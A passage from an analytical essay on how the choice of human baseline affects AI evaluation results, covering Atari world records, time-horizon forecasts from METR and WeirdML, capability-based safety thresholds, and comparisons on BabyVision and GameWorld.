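Pressing buttons at random scores 0%, and matching the tester scores 100%. DQN reached a level comparable to the tester's across the 49 games, and later researchers kept the tester as their standard.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) called the professional game tester's scores a "beginner" baseline. A professional tester can still be a beginner at a particular game, because the job gives broad experience with games but little with any one of them. The paper compared the tester's scores with the world records for 58 games, along with those of Rainbow, an agent that added six improvements to DQN.

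| Player | Median, with the tester at 100% | Mean, with the tester at 100% | Median, with the record at 100% | Mean, with the record at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 200% | 800% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| World-record holders | 4,400% | 99,300% | 100% | 100% |

Rainbow's two medians can both be right, as a game with typical scores shows. If random play scores 100 points, the tester 600, Rainbow 1,100 and the record holder 22,100, then Rainbow's gain over random play is 1,000 points. That is twice the tester's gain of 500 but only 4.5% of the record holder's gain of 22,000. Rainbow beat the record in 2 of the 58 games.

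The choice between mean and median also matters. Rainbow was twice as good as the tester by the median but eight times as good by the mean, because a few games with very high scores pull the mean up.

World records are also a flawed baseline because players set them over several hours, whereas Rainbow's games stopped after 30 minutes. In some easy games, an agent never dies, and its score depends mostly on how long it plays. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and tested it with and without the time limit. Without the limit, it beat the record in three games instead of one, but its median score rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%, so the limit explains very little of the gap on a typical game.

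A record is also the best result from everyone who has tried to set one, and some games attract far more competitors than others. An agent could therefore match the record on an obscure game and fall far short of it on a famous one, even if it plays both equally well.

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) recommends judging superhuman performance against human world records. It disputes the claim that an agent became superhuman by beating the usual human baseline on all 57 games in a later version of the Atari benchmark. The objection is right if "superhuman" means better than any human. But records would be a poor standard for an agent meant to play about as well as an ordinary person, since almost every human could not match them.

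### How far a wrong baseline moves a date

Forecasters often ask when AI will reach a human level, and an error in the baseline changes the answer. Suppose a capability doubles every D months, as METR's time horizons roughly do. If it starts at h₀, then after t months it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

It reaches a human baseline B when t = D × log₂(B/h₀). If the right baseline is k times as high, the crossing comes later by

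delay = D × log₂ k

The starting level cancels out, so the delay depends only on the size of the error and the speed of progress.

| Error in the baseline | Delay if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| Factor of 5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Factor of 18 | 15 months | 29 months |

METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026. The table uses factors of 5 and 18 because METR's contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than its maintainers. Those comparisons were mostly on very short jobs, so 15 months is probably too long a delay for day-long work. The table also shows that a baseline error shifts the forecast date less when progress is fast. An error that could have shifted it by more than two years at the older rate would now shift it by about 15 months.

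The formula doesn't apply to percentages, which can't keep doubling. For those, dividing the gap in points by the monthly gain gives a rough estimate of the time in months. The best GameWorld success rate rose from 21.2% in April 2026 to 63.3% in October, or about seven points a month, with both a better harness and a newer model contributing. At that pace, covering the 22 points between the two students' scores would take about three months. Progress might well slow near the top, where the remaining tasks are harder.

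### When the growth rate is wrong too

An error that scales all human times by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, as the reanalysis of METR's data found, but an error that grows with task difficulty changes it. If a baseline overstates human times by a factor of k₁ at the start of a period and k₂ at the end, the trend includes log₂(k₂/k₁) doublings that did not happen.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates AI time horizons on WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. Its author could not afford to time people on the tasks, so he asked four language models how long a median AI researcher working without AI would need to reach each of five scores. By those estimates, time horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months.

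The author also estimated the times for three of the tasks before he saw the models' answers. His estimates were about a third of the models' at the lowest score and an eighth at the highest. When he adjusted all the times to match his own, the horizons fell by a factor of 3 to 8, and the doubling time rose to 5.7 months.

The formula gives a similar answer. The original horizons grew 94-fold in 32 months, which is 6.6 doublings. If the overestimate grew from 3-fold to 8-fold over that period, it accounts for log₂(8/3) = 1.4 of those doublings. The other 5.2 would mean one doubling every 6.2 months, slightly slower than the author's adjusted figure, which was fitted to ten models rather than just the first and last.

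The author considers the trend much more reliable than the absolute horizons. The results support this view, since the adjustment changed the horizons by hundreds of percent but the doubling time by 19%, and the uncertainty ranges for the two doubling times overlap. But the adjustment relies on one person's guesses about three tasks, and nobody has timed a human on any of the 17. The 19% difference also affects forecasts, since a tenfold increase in the horizon takes 16 months at the faster rate and 19 at the slower one.

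The WeirdML and METR baselines also differ in access to AI. WeirdML's imaginary researcher has no AI help, while METR let its baseliners use language models on one group of tasks. The adjusted WeirdML horizons agree closely with METR's, but the WeirdML analysis describes this as probably a coincidence.

### Consequences for safety thresholds

A developer that promises stronger safeguards once its models become dangerous has to define "dangerous", and a human baseline is one way to do it. Suppose that undergraduates average 15% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, trained technicians 30% and leading specialists 60%. Suppose also that a technician's skill is enough to cause serious harm.

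If the developer sets its threshold at the undergraduates' score, a model that scores 20% crosses it too early. The safeguards may then block legitimate researchers for no benefit, and staff may take the next warning less seriously. If the developer uses the leading specialists' score, a model that scores 40% stays below the threshold even though it is already better than the technicians. AI Frontiers similarly criticized thresholds that real virologists would fail to meet.

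Slow baseliners lengthen a model's measured time horizon and make the model look more alarming than it should, while unusually fast ones do the opposite. If fast baseliners cut estimated task lengths by a factor of five, measured time horizons cross a fixed threshold about eight months late at the current rate of progress. A developer that releases a new model every two months would release four in that time.

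Uncertainty in the baseline should also be treated differently in safety decisions than in advertising. Suppose the technicians' 30% comes from eight people whose scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average technician is then about 20 to 40%. A company should wait until its model scores above 40% before advertising it as better than technicians. But to avoid releasing a dangerous model, it should act when the score reaches 20%, because the model may already be as good as the average technician. If it waited for 40%, it could miss the danger for several releases.

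Changing the human baseline between two models can make the danger appear to fall. For example, a model that scores 40% is at 133% of the human level if the report compares it with technicians, who score 30%. If the next model scores 50% but its report compares it with specialists, who score 60%, it is at 83%. The relative score has dropped by 50 points even though the second model is more capable. The developer can prevent this by continuing to report the old comparison alongside the new one.

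Developers also have an incentive to choose different baseline groups for different readers. A company could compare its model with average professionals on a product page and with the field's best specialists in a safety report, and both comparisons could be accurate. The disclosures *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for would help outsiders notice the difference, but they don't require the company to use the same group in both places.

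When a study measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous, the measured gain can depend on the participants' experience. Suppose access to the model raises beginners' success rate from 5% to 35% and trained biologists' from 80% to 90%. A study that recruits only trained biologists would report a gain of 10 points and miss the 30-point gain among beginners. Trained biologists can also gain more than beginners, if beginners know too little to follow the model's advice. Developers should therefore test the people they are worried about, and probably the groups one level of experience above and below them.

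### When different baselines are justified

Evaluators can argue that different kinds of question call for different kinds of baseline. *VISTA* mainly argues that a better harness improves the same model. Its evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the BabyVision questions rose from 41.0% with a minimal set-up to 63.2% with the better harness, and that comparison doesn't depend on the paper's human scores.

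A benchmark can justifiably have two baselines, without averaging them, when each has a stated purpose. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 94.1% for adults on the full benchmark, against 49.7% for the best model tested. In a pilot study with children, the same model was about 20% behind six-year-olds. The adult baseline shows how far the model is from mature human vision, while the children's baseline is the better comparison for a claim about skills that people develop early.

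To justify using different baseline groups for different questions, evaluators need to state each question, choose people who suit it before seeing the model's score, and report which group each result refers to. A company that switches from technicians to specialists after its model outscores the technicians can't fairly say that it had a different question in mind.

The defence fails when someone uses the separate results to answer a single question, such as whether AI has reached human level at visual tasks. A reader of *VISTA* might conclude that its model is better than people at browser games and worse at visual puzzles. The conclusion about puzzles looks safe, because the 29-point gap on BabyVision is very large and the questions don't need a degree, but the conclusion about games depends partly on one student. If the paper had used the practised student, the model would be 14 points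 behind people on GameWorld, though still further behind on BabyVision.

The best way to compare results across benchmarks would be to test one group of people on all of them. Thirty adults could play the ten public AI GameStore games in about 20 minutes each and spend the rest of a day on the BabyVision questions and samples from the other two benchmarks. Their scores would also help interpret the existing baselines. If GameWorld's novice outscored 25 of the 30, the model's lead over the novice would be much more impressive than it looks now, but if 25 of them outscored the novice, the model might be worse than the average person.
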